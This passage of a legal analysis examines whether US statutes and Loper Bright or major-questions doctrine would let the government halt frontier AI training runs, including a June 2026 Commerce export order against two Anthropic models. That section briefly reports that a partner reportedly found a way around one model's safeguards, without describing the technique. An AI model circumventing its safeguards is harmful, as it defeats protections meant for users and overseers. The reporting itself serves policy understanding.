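If the Act lapsed, Order B would lose one of its two statutes. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but work under existing ones can continue. It is less clear whether a 180-day halt already in progress could continue, since a halt isn't a contract.

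Title I of the DPA expires, but section 708 is one of the few provisions that don't. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defense, with the President's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such agreements to pause training runs or limit how fast they grow. So even during a lapse, a President could help developers who wanted to stop together, but he couldn't use the Act to make them stop.

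The President also cannot use the DPA to take over a data center. The 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations and certain devices in a war or national emergency. The devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation across a very wide band of frequencies, and a working computer does emit some. But they must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", because Congress was worried that enemy aircraft would navigate by American radio signals. A data center is not useful for navigation at that distance, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that courts would apply the section to AI systems.

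Section 606(d) lets the President close facilities for wire communication, a description that fits a networked data center somewhat better. But it requires a state or threat of war, and a developer could disconnect its data center from outside networks and keep training.

### Statutes for a single training run

Apart from export control law, the statutes in the Institute for Law & AI's survey offer little support for Order C. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices that are likely to injure consumers, and it has made companies delete models they built with illegally collected data. The Commission would have to show that a model still in training was likely to cause such an injury. It also normally needs a hearing or a court order before it can make a company stop, and Order C is only a letter.

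The Atomic Energy Act addresses a danger closer to the kind that might prompt a halt. It controls secret data on nuclear weapon design, whoever produces it, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation. The survey suggests the Energy Department could issue regulations treating some models as likely to produce such data. To stop a training run on that basis, the government might have to show in advance that the developer had reason to believe someone would use the model to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The developer could reply that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

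The survey was deliberately overinclusive, but its short answer to whether existing law allows a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI is "no". Mark and Scher write more bluntly that "no agency has the authority to implement upstream restrictions on frontier AI", meaning limits on how companies develop models rather than how people use them. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can regulate AI in a medical device but has no general power over the training of the underlying model.

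Their finding deserves some weight because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the work, favors a halt to the most dangerous AI development and has no obvious interest in concluding that the government lacks the power. But the institute, which now publishes the paper as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), calls it a starting point and says the subject is outside its team's expertise. The paper also concedes that emergency legislation may allow restrictions in a true emergency, and it doesn't analyze IEEPA's text. Its conclusion therefore counts against Order C more directly than against Order B.

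| Statute | Best words for a halt | Worst obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | "Prevent or prohibit" any "use" of property | A foreigner must have an interest in the property |
| DPA Title I, allocation | "Allocate materials, services, and facilities" | A halt supplies nothing to the national defense |
| DPA Title I, priorities | Companies must put federal contracts first | The government must pay for the computing and have a defense use for it |
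| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Power to close a "device" that emits radiation | The device must be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | "Unfair" practices that are "likely" to injure consumers | The agency must show likely injury from an unfinished model |
| Atomic Energy Act | Court orders against "acts or practices" that violate the Act | The government must link an unfinished model to secret nuclear data |

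## Judging the statute without deference after Loper Bright

For forty years the government could win a dispute over an unclear statute with a reasonable reading, even if it wasn't the best one. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as Chevron deference, in June 2024. To defend Order B, the government would now have to persuade a court that its reading of "allocate" in the DPA, or of "any interest" in IEEPA, is the best one. Courts still defer to officials on other matters, such as how dangerous a training run is likely to be.

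### Chevron's two steps

The rule came from a dispute over air pollution. The Clean Air Act required states to have a permit system for building or modifying "stationary sources" of pollution, but it left unclear whether a source was a whole plant or each polluting device inside it. If each device was a source, a factory needed a permit to replace a boiler with one that polluted more. If the whole plant was the source, the factory could avoid the permit by cutting pollution elsewhere on the site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984).

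The Court set out two steps. At the first, the judge used the ordinary methods of reading a statute to find out whether Congress had addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge went on to the second step and had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have chosen a different one. The Court later explained this as a presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it wants the agency to fill it, because agencies employ experts and answer to an elected President. More than 18,000 court decisions cite *Chevron*, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025).

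A halt order would have been unlikely to receive Chevron deference even in 2023. By then the Court had largely confined Chevron to readings that an agency adopted through public rulemaking or a formal hearing, and it had refused to apply it to questions of deep economic and political significance. The letter in Order C probably would not qualify as either procedure, and a 180-day halt across the industry would probably raise a question of that significance. The Commerce Department's regulations on allocation orders, which describe orders to stop using a facility, had a better chance of receiving deference. Losing that chance is probably the main way Loper Bright hurts the government here.

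### The single best reading

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* concerned Atlantic herring boats. A 2020 agency rule required some of them to hire and pay the observers who monitored their catch, at a cost of up to $710 a day. The fisheries statute expressly required three other groups to pay for observers but had no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. Two appeals courts deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, so it did not decide who had to pay for the observers.

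Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 6–3 majority, relied on the APA's instruction that the reviewing court decide "all relevant questions of law". He rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that an ambiguity in a statute means Congress wanted the agency to resolve it, because Congress often leaves statutes unclear by accident. Courts look for the best reading of an unclear statute when no agency is involved, and he saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency has offered its own reading: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." He added that deference was least appropriate on the scope of an agency's own power, which is what a developer would dispute.

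The Supreme Court's *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), from the companion case to *Loper Bright*, show what this means in a close case. Martinez, the lawyer for the fishing companies, imagined a judge who was 52% confident in one reading and 48% in the other. He said that judge still had a best reading and should apply it. Justice Kagan replied that *Chevron* was never a tiebreaker for hard cases, and that judges deferred only after they had tried every interpretive tool and still found a gap.

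After *Loper Bright*, a judge who was 52% confident that "allocate" does not include a ban would have to rule against the government on that point. Under *Chevron*, the same judge might have called the word ambiguous and upheld the order, if the other conditions for deference were met.

The change also makes interpretations more stable. Under *Chevron*, an agency could reverse its reading of an ambiguous statute when a new administration took office. Justice Gorsuch complained at oral argument that the rules for broadband had gone back and forth this way. Courts now look for the statute's best reading, which doesn't change with the President. If the Supreme Court held that Title I of the DPA doesn't cover a halt, a later President couldn't revive the power by reinterpreting the Act. Congress would have to amend it.

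*Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. This wouldn't help a President defending Order B, because no court has upheld a training halt under either statute.

Government lawyers might argue that *Loper Bright* doesn't apply to the President, since it relied on the APA and the President isn't an agency. That argument would probably fail. Roberts traced the courts' duty to interpret the law back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), long before the APA, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wrote separately that Chevron deference also violated the Constitution. In *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted IEEPA for itself even though the President had signed the orders. The justices said they claimed no special competence in economics or foreign affairs, only the role the Constitution assigns them.

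### What an official reading is still worth

Judges may still consult an agency's reading of a statute. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court said the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been. These qualities can give the view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". *Loper Bright* kept this approach and added that a reading may be especially useful if officials adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and have held to it since.

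The government could support its reading of the DPA with the Korean War limits on metals, which officials imposed soon after Congress passed the Act. Those limits are good evidence that allocating a material can include restricting who uses it, but weaker evidence that it can include leaving the material idle. A legal memo written in the week of Order B would add little, because its reading would be new and the lawyers who wrote it would have an obvious reason to favor it.

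IEEPA's history is worse for the government. Presidents have regularly used the statute against foreign governments, groups and individuals since 1977. But no President had ever found a power to raise revenue in it, and the majority in *Learning Resources* treated that as strong evidence that the power didn't exist. A developer could make much the same argument about a power to stop American companies from using their own computers.

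Courts have not settled how much weight *Skidmore* requires them to give an agency's interpretation. Justice Kagan predicted in her *Loper Bright* dissent that judges would argue about what "respect" means, as they had about "ambiguity." Craig found that lower courts were diverging on the question within six months of the decision.

In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) take a narrow view of when official readings carry weight. They think the Supreme Court's decisions in its 2024–25 term give them weight through two old rules, which favor readings that date from a statute's passage and readings that officials have held consistently. On that view, the Commerce Department's knowledge of AI wouldn't make its reading of "allocate" any more persuasive. Both work for Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and Mulvey represented fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, so they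 have a stake in reading the decision broadly. In the opinion itself, the Court is a little more generous, allowing that an agency's reading may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

### Statutes that hand over the judgment

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave an official a choice. An express delegation, meaning statutory words that hand a judgment to an official, survives *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court described three forms:

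- A statute may leave a term for an agency to define. Federal wage law exempts some workers who provide companionship to people who can't care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". Another statute makes companies report nuclear plant defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines.
- A statute may let an agency "fill up the details" of a scheme, a phrase from an 1825 case.
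- A statute may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". For example, the EPA must regulate certain emissions from power plants if it finds that doing so is "appropriate and necessary".

When a statute appears to delegate a judgment to an agency, the court first decides for itself whether Congress did so and whether the Constitution allowed it. The court then determines the limits of the delegation. Within those limits, it asks only whether the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making.

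An agency can still lose on that last check. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency had decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate" without considering the cost. The Supreme Court accepted that the word was broad but held that the agency had acted unreasonably, because nobody would normally call a rule appropriate without looking at its disadvantages. An agency that issued Order C under a similar word would therefore be wise to consider what a 30-day pause would cost the developer, as well as the danger of continuing.

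### "Necessary or appropriate" in the DPA

Title I of the DPA clearly delegates some discretion to the President, since it lets him allocate resources as he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can decide how to allocate them, including on what conditions and to what extent, but not what counts as allocating. Congress can also delegate the power to define a statutory term, as it did in the wage law, but Title I has no language giving the President that power over "allocate".

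Suppose a President finds that any training run above 10^26 operations is likely to produce a model that foreign spies could steal and use against the power grid. A judge who found this far-fetched would have little room to substitute her own opinion. But even if she were convinced of the danger, she would have to rule that Title I didn't authorize the order if she thought "allocate" didn't cover a ban.

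| Question about Order B under the DPA | Who decides | How the court approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Does "allocate" include forbidding all use for large training runs? | The court | It finds the best reading, and the government's view can only persuade |
| Does "national defense" include protecting power grids? | The court | It reads the definition that Congress wrote |
| Would a halt help protect them? | The President | It gives his judgment great deference |
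| Are 10^26 operations and 180 days the right limits? | The President | It gives his choice great deference, but an agency that chose the limits would have to explain them |

The government's best reply is that the President may choose the extent of an allocation, even if he chooses zero. It could also cite section 704 of the Act, which lets him issue the regulations and orders he considers appropriate to carry out the Act. But the court would still decide whether idling chips counts as allocating them, and section 704 supports an order only if the rest of the Act covers what the order does.

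### The oil import case and IEEPA

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gives the President discretion in stronger terms. If imports of a product threaten national security, the President may "take such action . . . as he deems necessary" to adjust them. President Ford used the section to raise license fees on imported oil. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that he could, even though Congress had not mentioned fees in that part of the statute.

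The government relied on *Algonquin* to defend the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend *Algonquin*, saying that IEEPA lacks section 232's "sweeping, discretion-conferring language". It also noted that other parts of section 232 mention duties, while IEEPA never does.

The DPA falls between section 232 and IEEPA. Its phrase "deems necessary or appropriate" closely resembles section 232's wording and has no counterpart in IEEPA's list of verbs. But section 232 lets the President choose any "action" that adjusts imports, so he decides both whether action is needed and what form it takes. In Title I of the DPA, Congress chose the means itself when it wrote "allocate". *Algonquin* would therefore help the government show that the President's judgment deserves respect, but it would do less to show that a ban is an allocation.

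IEEPA contains one express delegation that the government could use. Section 1704 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the President issue regulations, "including regulations prescribing definitions", needed to exercise his IEEPA powers. A President might try to define a foreign "interest" in property to include a small shareholding in the company that owns it. This looks much like the wage law example, so a court might allow him some leeway in borderline cases.

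It probably wouldn't allow him that much. The definitions must be necessary for exercising powers that Congress granted, and this one would remove the foreign-interest limit on those powers. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected the Treasury's broad reading of a neighboring word, "property". The Treasury had used IEEPA to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where cryptocurrency came from. The court held that some of the service's software, which ran by itself and could not be owned or altered by anyone, was not property under the statute.

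### Facts and predictions

The APA section that requires courts to decide questions of law also requires deference to agencies on facts and policy. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) illustrates both standards. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court rejected the board's environmental review because it included too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause.

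The Supreme Court reversed. It stated that courts review an agency's interpretation of a statute *de novo*, or afresh. Mulvey and Pepson treat this statement as settling what *Loper Bright* had left unclear. But the Court said the board's choices about how far to look and how much detail to include deserved substantial deference, because they depended on facts and policy. A judge should ask whether such choices were reasonable and reasonably explained, and should defer most when an agency makes scientific judgments or predictions.

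A finding that a training run is dangerous is largely a prediction, and a judge has no good way to settle expert disagreements about it. If the Commerce Department issued Order C with a serious technical assessment, a court would be unlikely to reject the assessment just because the company's scientists disagreed. The company would usually do better to argue that the statute doesn't cover training runs.

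Some questions mix law and fact. *Loper Bright* discussed *Gray v. Powell* (1941), in which the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's conclusion that a railroad wasn't a coal "producer". But the Court decided for itself whether the words "other disposal" of coal covered a transaction that didn't transfer ownership. Similarly, a court might defer to a finding that a given data center is important to national defense but decide for itself whether a half-trained model is a "material". Roberts conceded that the Court had not applied this kind of deference consistently even in the 1940s, so a developer couldn't be sure which approach a judge would take to a mixed question.

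### How courts have used the decision

Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months. Craig analyzed the decisions from that period, including 111 from the federal appeals courts and 121 trial court decisions that discussed the case seriously. Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions, such as orders, more than 60% of the time.

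These figures suggest that an agency carrying out Order B through a new rule would face more risk than one sending the single letter in Order C. But they don't give the odds for either order, because challengers choose which rules to attack and often where to sue. Craig also thinks that many of the rules would have failed even under *Chevron*, and a letter stopping a frontier training run would be far more unusual than most agency orders.

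The Supreme Court has since applied the principle beyond direct challenges to agency action. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued a company over unwanted faxes, and the lower courts treated a federal agency's reading of the statute as binding. The Court held that a trial court in such an enforcement case must normally interpret the statute for itself, while giving the agency's reading appropriate respect. So if a developer ignored a halt order and the government sued to enforce it, the developer could probably argue that the statute didn't authorize the order, unless Congress had barred that defense.

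### Whether broad words bring deference back

At the *Relentless* argument in January 2024, Justice Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine a sweeping AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies, according to WatersTechnology's *Chevron's absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*. The newsletter Brainyacts quotes her as saying that such a law would inevitably have gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on the subject. She added that the Court didn't even know what the questions about AI were. In her dissent that June, she listed rules on AI development among the matters on which courts would now play a commanding role.

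Justice Thomas, who voted to end *Chevron*, has also doubted the Court's competence on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026) reports that he said of AI in April 2026, "I don't even know what that is." He wanted clearer legislation, whereas Kagan wanted judges to listen to agencies when the legislation was unclear.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the deference that *Loper Bright* ended is restored by its exception for delegations. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), from an environmental law group, emphasizes that delegations of discretion remain lawful and that Congress often makes them. Words like "appropriate" and "necessary" are common in regulatory statutes. If each gives an agency room to choose, the agency could win many of the cases it would have won under *Chevron*. It would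 argue that Congress had given it discretion rather than that the statute was ambiguous.

Mulvey and Pepson expect *Loper Bright* to restrain delegations too. They think the Supreme Court now uses it, together with the demand for clear authorization on major questions, to keep Congress from giving away too much power and agencies from exceeding what they are given. Kagan's dissent offers some support for the idea that agencies will find the new rule harder to use. She pointed out that judges must now work out the extent of each delegation statute by statute, and that Justice Scalia had supported *Chevron* partly because it avoided the uncertainty and litigation that approach caused.

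The text of *Loper Bright* favors a middle position. It says flexible words set "limits" within which an agency may regulate, so the agency has real discretion, but only over the subject Congress assigned to it. If a statute let an official stop any training run he considered dangerous, courts would again defer a great deal, because the legal test would be the official's own judgment of danger. The DPA and IEEPA give the President similar freedom to judge threats, but a court would still decide for itself whether they allow him to stop a training run.

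## The June 2026 Commerce order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control order against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours. This is the closest real case to Order C, because an official sent a letter to one company and cited an existing statute. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether the statute allowed it.

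### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from wide release because the model was good at hacking. On June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against that use. Three days later it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter's central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located.

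A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter mentioned a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The letter gave no details of the risk.

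The two sides disagreed about what had happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to pull the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

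On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

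### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Exporters normally check a published list to see whether they need a license, but the bureau can also write privately to tell one company that a particular export now needs one. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, and the bureau doesn't have to ask for public comment first.

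According to Just Security, the bureau has regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, and they often come before a public restriction. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the Secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", a description that fits Lutnick's letter almost exactly.

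However, section 4817 applies only to technology that the government has "identified" through a process that the section sets out. Several agencies must take part and consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States, and the process must include a public comment period. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. This section doesn't require the identification process, but it is hard to see how a rule about countries like China and Russia supports a license requirement for a customer in Canada. The government might reply that a Chinese agent could use a Canadian account, but that is true of almost any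 online service, and accepting the argument would make the list of countries pointless. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the risk finding a factual basis, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

Section 4817 could support a worldwide control if the government had completed the identification process, and section 744.22(b) could support a control imposed quickly and aimed at a few countries. The letter quickly imposed a worldwide control, which neither provision clearly allows.

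### Whether Commerce had to consult other agencies

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the identification process and, if not, what basis it claimed for skipping it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review.

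This doesn't really answer the objection. Kessler may well be right that the bureau can send these letters without other departments' approval. But section 4817 requires agencies to work together earlier, when they decide which technologies count as emerging. Under that section, an "is informed" letter is a way to control a technology that has already been through that process.

The government's best answer might be a November 2018 notice in which Commerce asked for public comment on controlling emerging technologies and included AI among its examples. That would be some evidence of a comment period, but Commerce was asking how to identify such technologies and did not identify any in the notice.

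### Whether using a model is an export

The license requirement covered only exports, reexports and transfers. The main objection to the order, on both legal grounds, is that using a model over the internet may not be any of these.

When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable, a computer running the model sends back an answer. The customer never receives the model's source code or its weights, which are the parameters set in training. Anyone who had the weights could run a copy of the model.

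BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and this reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares the technology or code with them in speech or writing. On a natural reading, using Fable reveals neither its weights nor its code, just as using a search engine doesn't reveal its code.

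The bureau itself long read the rules this way, concluding in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website after the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. After *Loper Bright*, this long-held view helps a challenger more than it helps the government.

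There are also signs that officials know how to cover cloud services when they mean to. The Treasury's Russia sanctions expressly cover some of them, though under a different statute, IEEPA. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks that power now. The bill is fairly weak evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't show what Congress meant in 2018.

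### The government's best reply

One possible reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities without obtaining its weights. It could do this by distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

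The analogy works for foreigners inside the country but not for customers abroad, since sending object code out of the country can be an export. The government would still need to explain what Anthropic sends abroad besides answers.

Rozenshtein offers a better argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use the items they cover, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. If a user in Beijing asks for help with such software and the model gives working instructions, those instructions have left the United States and are arguably technology. The government wouldn't have to show that the user had gained access to the model's weights or code.

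This argument seems right for some answers, but Fable also helps people write emails and plan holidays. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to argue that only a complete ban would work because Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. That depends on disputed facts about the jailbreak, on which judges are likely to defer to the government. But Lutnick's letter wasn't written to support this argument, since it required a license for the models rather than for particular kinds of answer, and didn't say which controlled items the answers would help someone develop or use.

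The order was easier to defend as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because a court could quite easily call it a release of technology if they handled the weights. A Biden administration rule had put some model weights on the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it, although the regulations still had a provision on foreign-made model weights in August 2026.

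The best reading is probably that ordinary remote use of a model is not an export, even if a few of the answers are, so the order would be too broad. But Commerce might still have won in court, because the exemption from the APA could mean that a challenger had to show a blatant error. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export, but calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible".

A challenger would have another argument under section 4817, which bars controls on anything protected by IEEPA's exemptions, including the one for informational materials that helped TikTok in 2020. Section 4817 refers to that exemption expressly, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. Whether a model or its answers count as informational materials is unsettled.

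### Anthropic's response and a customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order, called it a misunderstanding and negotiated. It said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier, with protections against political favoritism. Both statements were about deployment, so neither supports a power to halt training.

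Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

Anthropic had reasons to comply whether or not it thought the order was lawful. It faced criminal penalties, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks could end the restriction faster than a lawsuit. Other developers might make the same choice if they received a letter about a training run. The government could then get much of what it wanted without having to defend its reading of the statute.

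On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA, and sought a preliminary injunction.

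Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court was known to have ruled on its legality by early December. The government could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing is left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

Courts have ruled in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label and President Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. In a narrower case, a divided D.C. Circuit panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Those cases concern the government's power as a customer, so they offer little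 guidance on its power to restrict exports or training.

The episode is therefore better evidence of what officials will try than of how courts would rule. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

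### A similar letter about a training run

If the bureau sent a developer the same kind of letter about a half-trained model, the letter would have less effect than the one about Fable. Under the export regulations, passing technology or software between two people in the United States is not an export if neither is a foreign person. Nor is it a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change of user or use within a foreign country. American staff could therefore keep training the model in an American data center without a license.

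The letter could still disrupt a training run. Foreign researchers would have to stop working with the weights, and a developer that relied on those researchers might have to pause the run. A developer would also need a license to move the training to a data center abroad, since that would send the weights out of the country. But a company knows its employees' nationalities much better than its customers', so it could remove the foreign staff from the project and continue training rather than shut everything down as Anthropic did.

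To stop the run completely, the government would need power over what Americans do at home. The Export Control Reform Act comes closer to granting that power. Just Security notes that Commerce can require a license for activities it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. An official who thought a model would help people make biological weapons might cite this power in Order C. The developer would reply that it was training a general-purpose model, not developing a weapon.

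## Whether a training halt is a major question

The major questions doctrine requires clear congressional authorization when the government claims a vast power, so a court could rule against a training halt even if the statute's words could just about cover it. A court would very probably treat Order B, which stops large training runs across the industry, as a major question. Order C is harder to predict, because pausing one run for 30 days costs relatively little but may depend on a reading of the statute that would also allow much broader orders. The doctrine does not directly apply to Order A, because that order cites no statute.

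### The cases from tobacco to tariffs

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. Until then it had always denied having power over tobacco. It issued fairly modest rules aimed at children, including a ban on sales to anyone under 18 and restrictions on vending machines and advertising. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). It reasoned that because the FDA had found tobacco unsafe, its statute would require it to take cigarettes off the market. Congress had passed several laws on tobacco and clearly did not want that. The Court added that common sense should guide judges in deciding whether Congress has delegated a decision of such "economic and political magnitude".

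The Court reasoned similarly in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The EPA had read "air pollutant" in one part of the Clean Air Act to include greenhouse gases. That reading would have brought millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, under the agency's permit rules for the first time.

Two more cases came out of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who couldn't pay, citing a 1944 statute on the spread of disease that mentions measures like fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court ruled against it in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The Court also ruled against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), after the agency used its power over workplace hazards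 to require vaccination or weekly testing.

In the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had used a power to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". No existing coal plant could meet the limits by running more cleanly, so owners would have had to produce less electricity from coal or pay for more from gas, wind and solar. In the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Education Secretary had tried to cancel a large part of the country's student debt under a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency.

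The stakes were larger still in *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case. Chief Justice Roberts used the government's own projections to show their size, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined.

| Case | Power the executive claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | To regulate tobacco as a drug | An entire industry, whose products the agency would have had to ban |
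| *Utility Air* (2014) | To require permits for greenhouse gases | Millions of small sources |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | To stop evictions | Nearly $50 billion, and 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | To require vaccination or weekly tests | 84 million workers |
| *West Virginia* (2022) | To move electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs, with coal's share falling from 38% to 27% |
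| *Nebraska* (2023) | To cancel student debt | $430 billion and 43 million borrowers |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | To impose tariffs under IEEPA | $4 trillion off the deficit and trade agreements worth $15 trillion |

In these decisions, the justices looked mainly for five signs that a question was major: economic size, political controversy, the novelty of the claimed power, a mismatch with the agency's expertise, and intrusion on matters Congress has kept for itself.

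### What a halt would cost

The Supreme Court has never said how much money makes a question major. *Major Floodgates* (Jacobi and Monast, 2024) observes that the economic impact in the Court's major questions cases has generally been $50 billion or more. The figures are often rough. In *Alabama Realtors*, for example, the parties disagreed about what the eviction ban cost landlords, so the Court used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental assistance as a "reasonable proxy".

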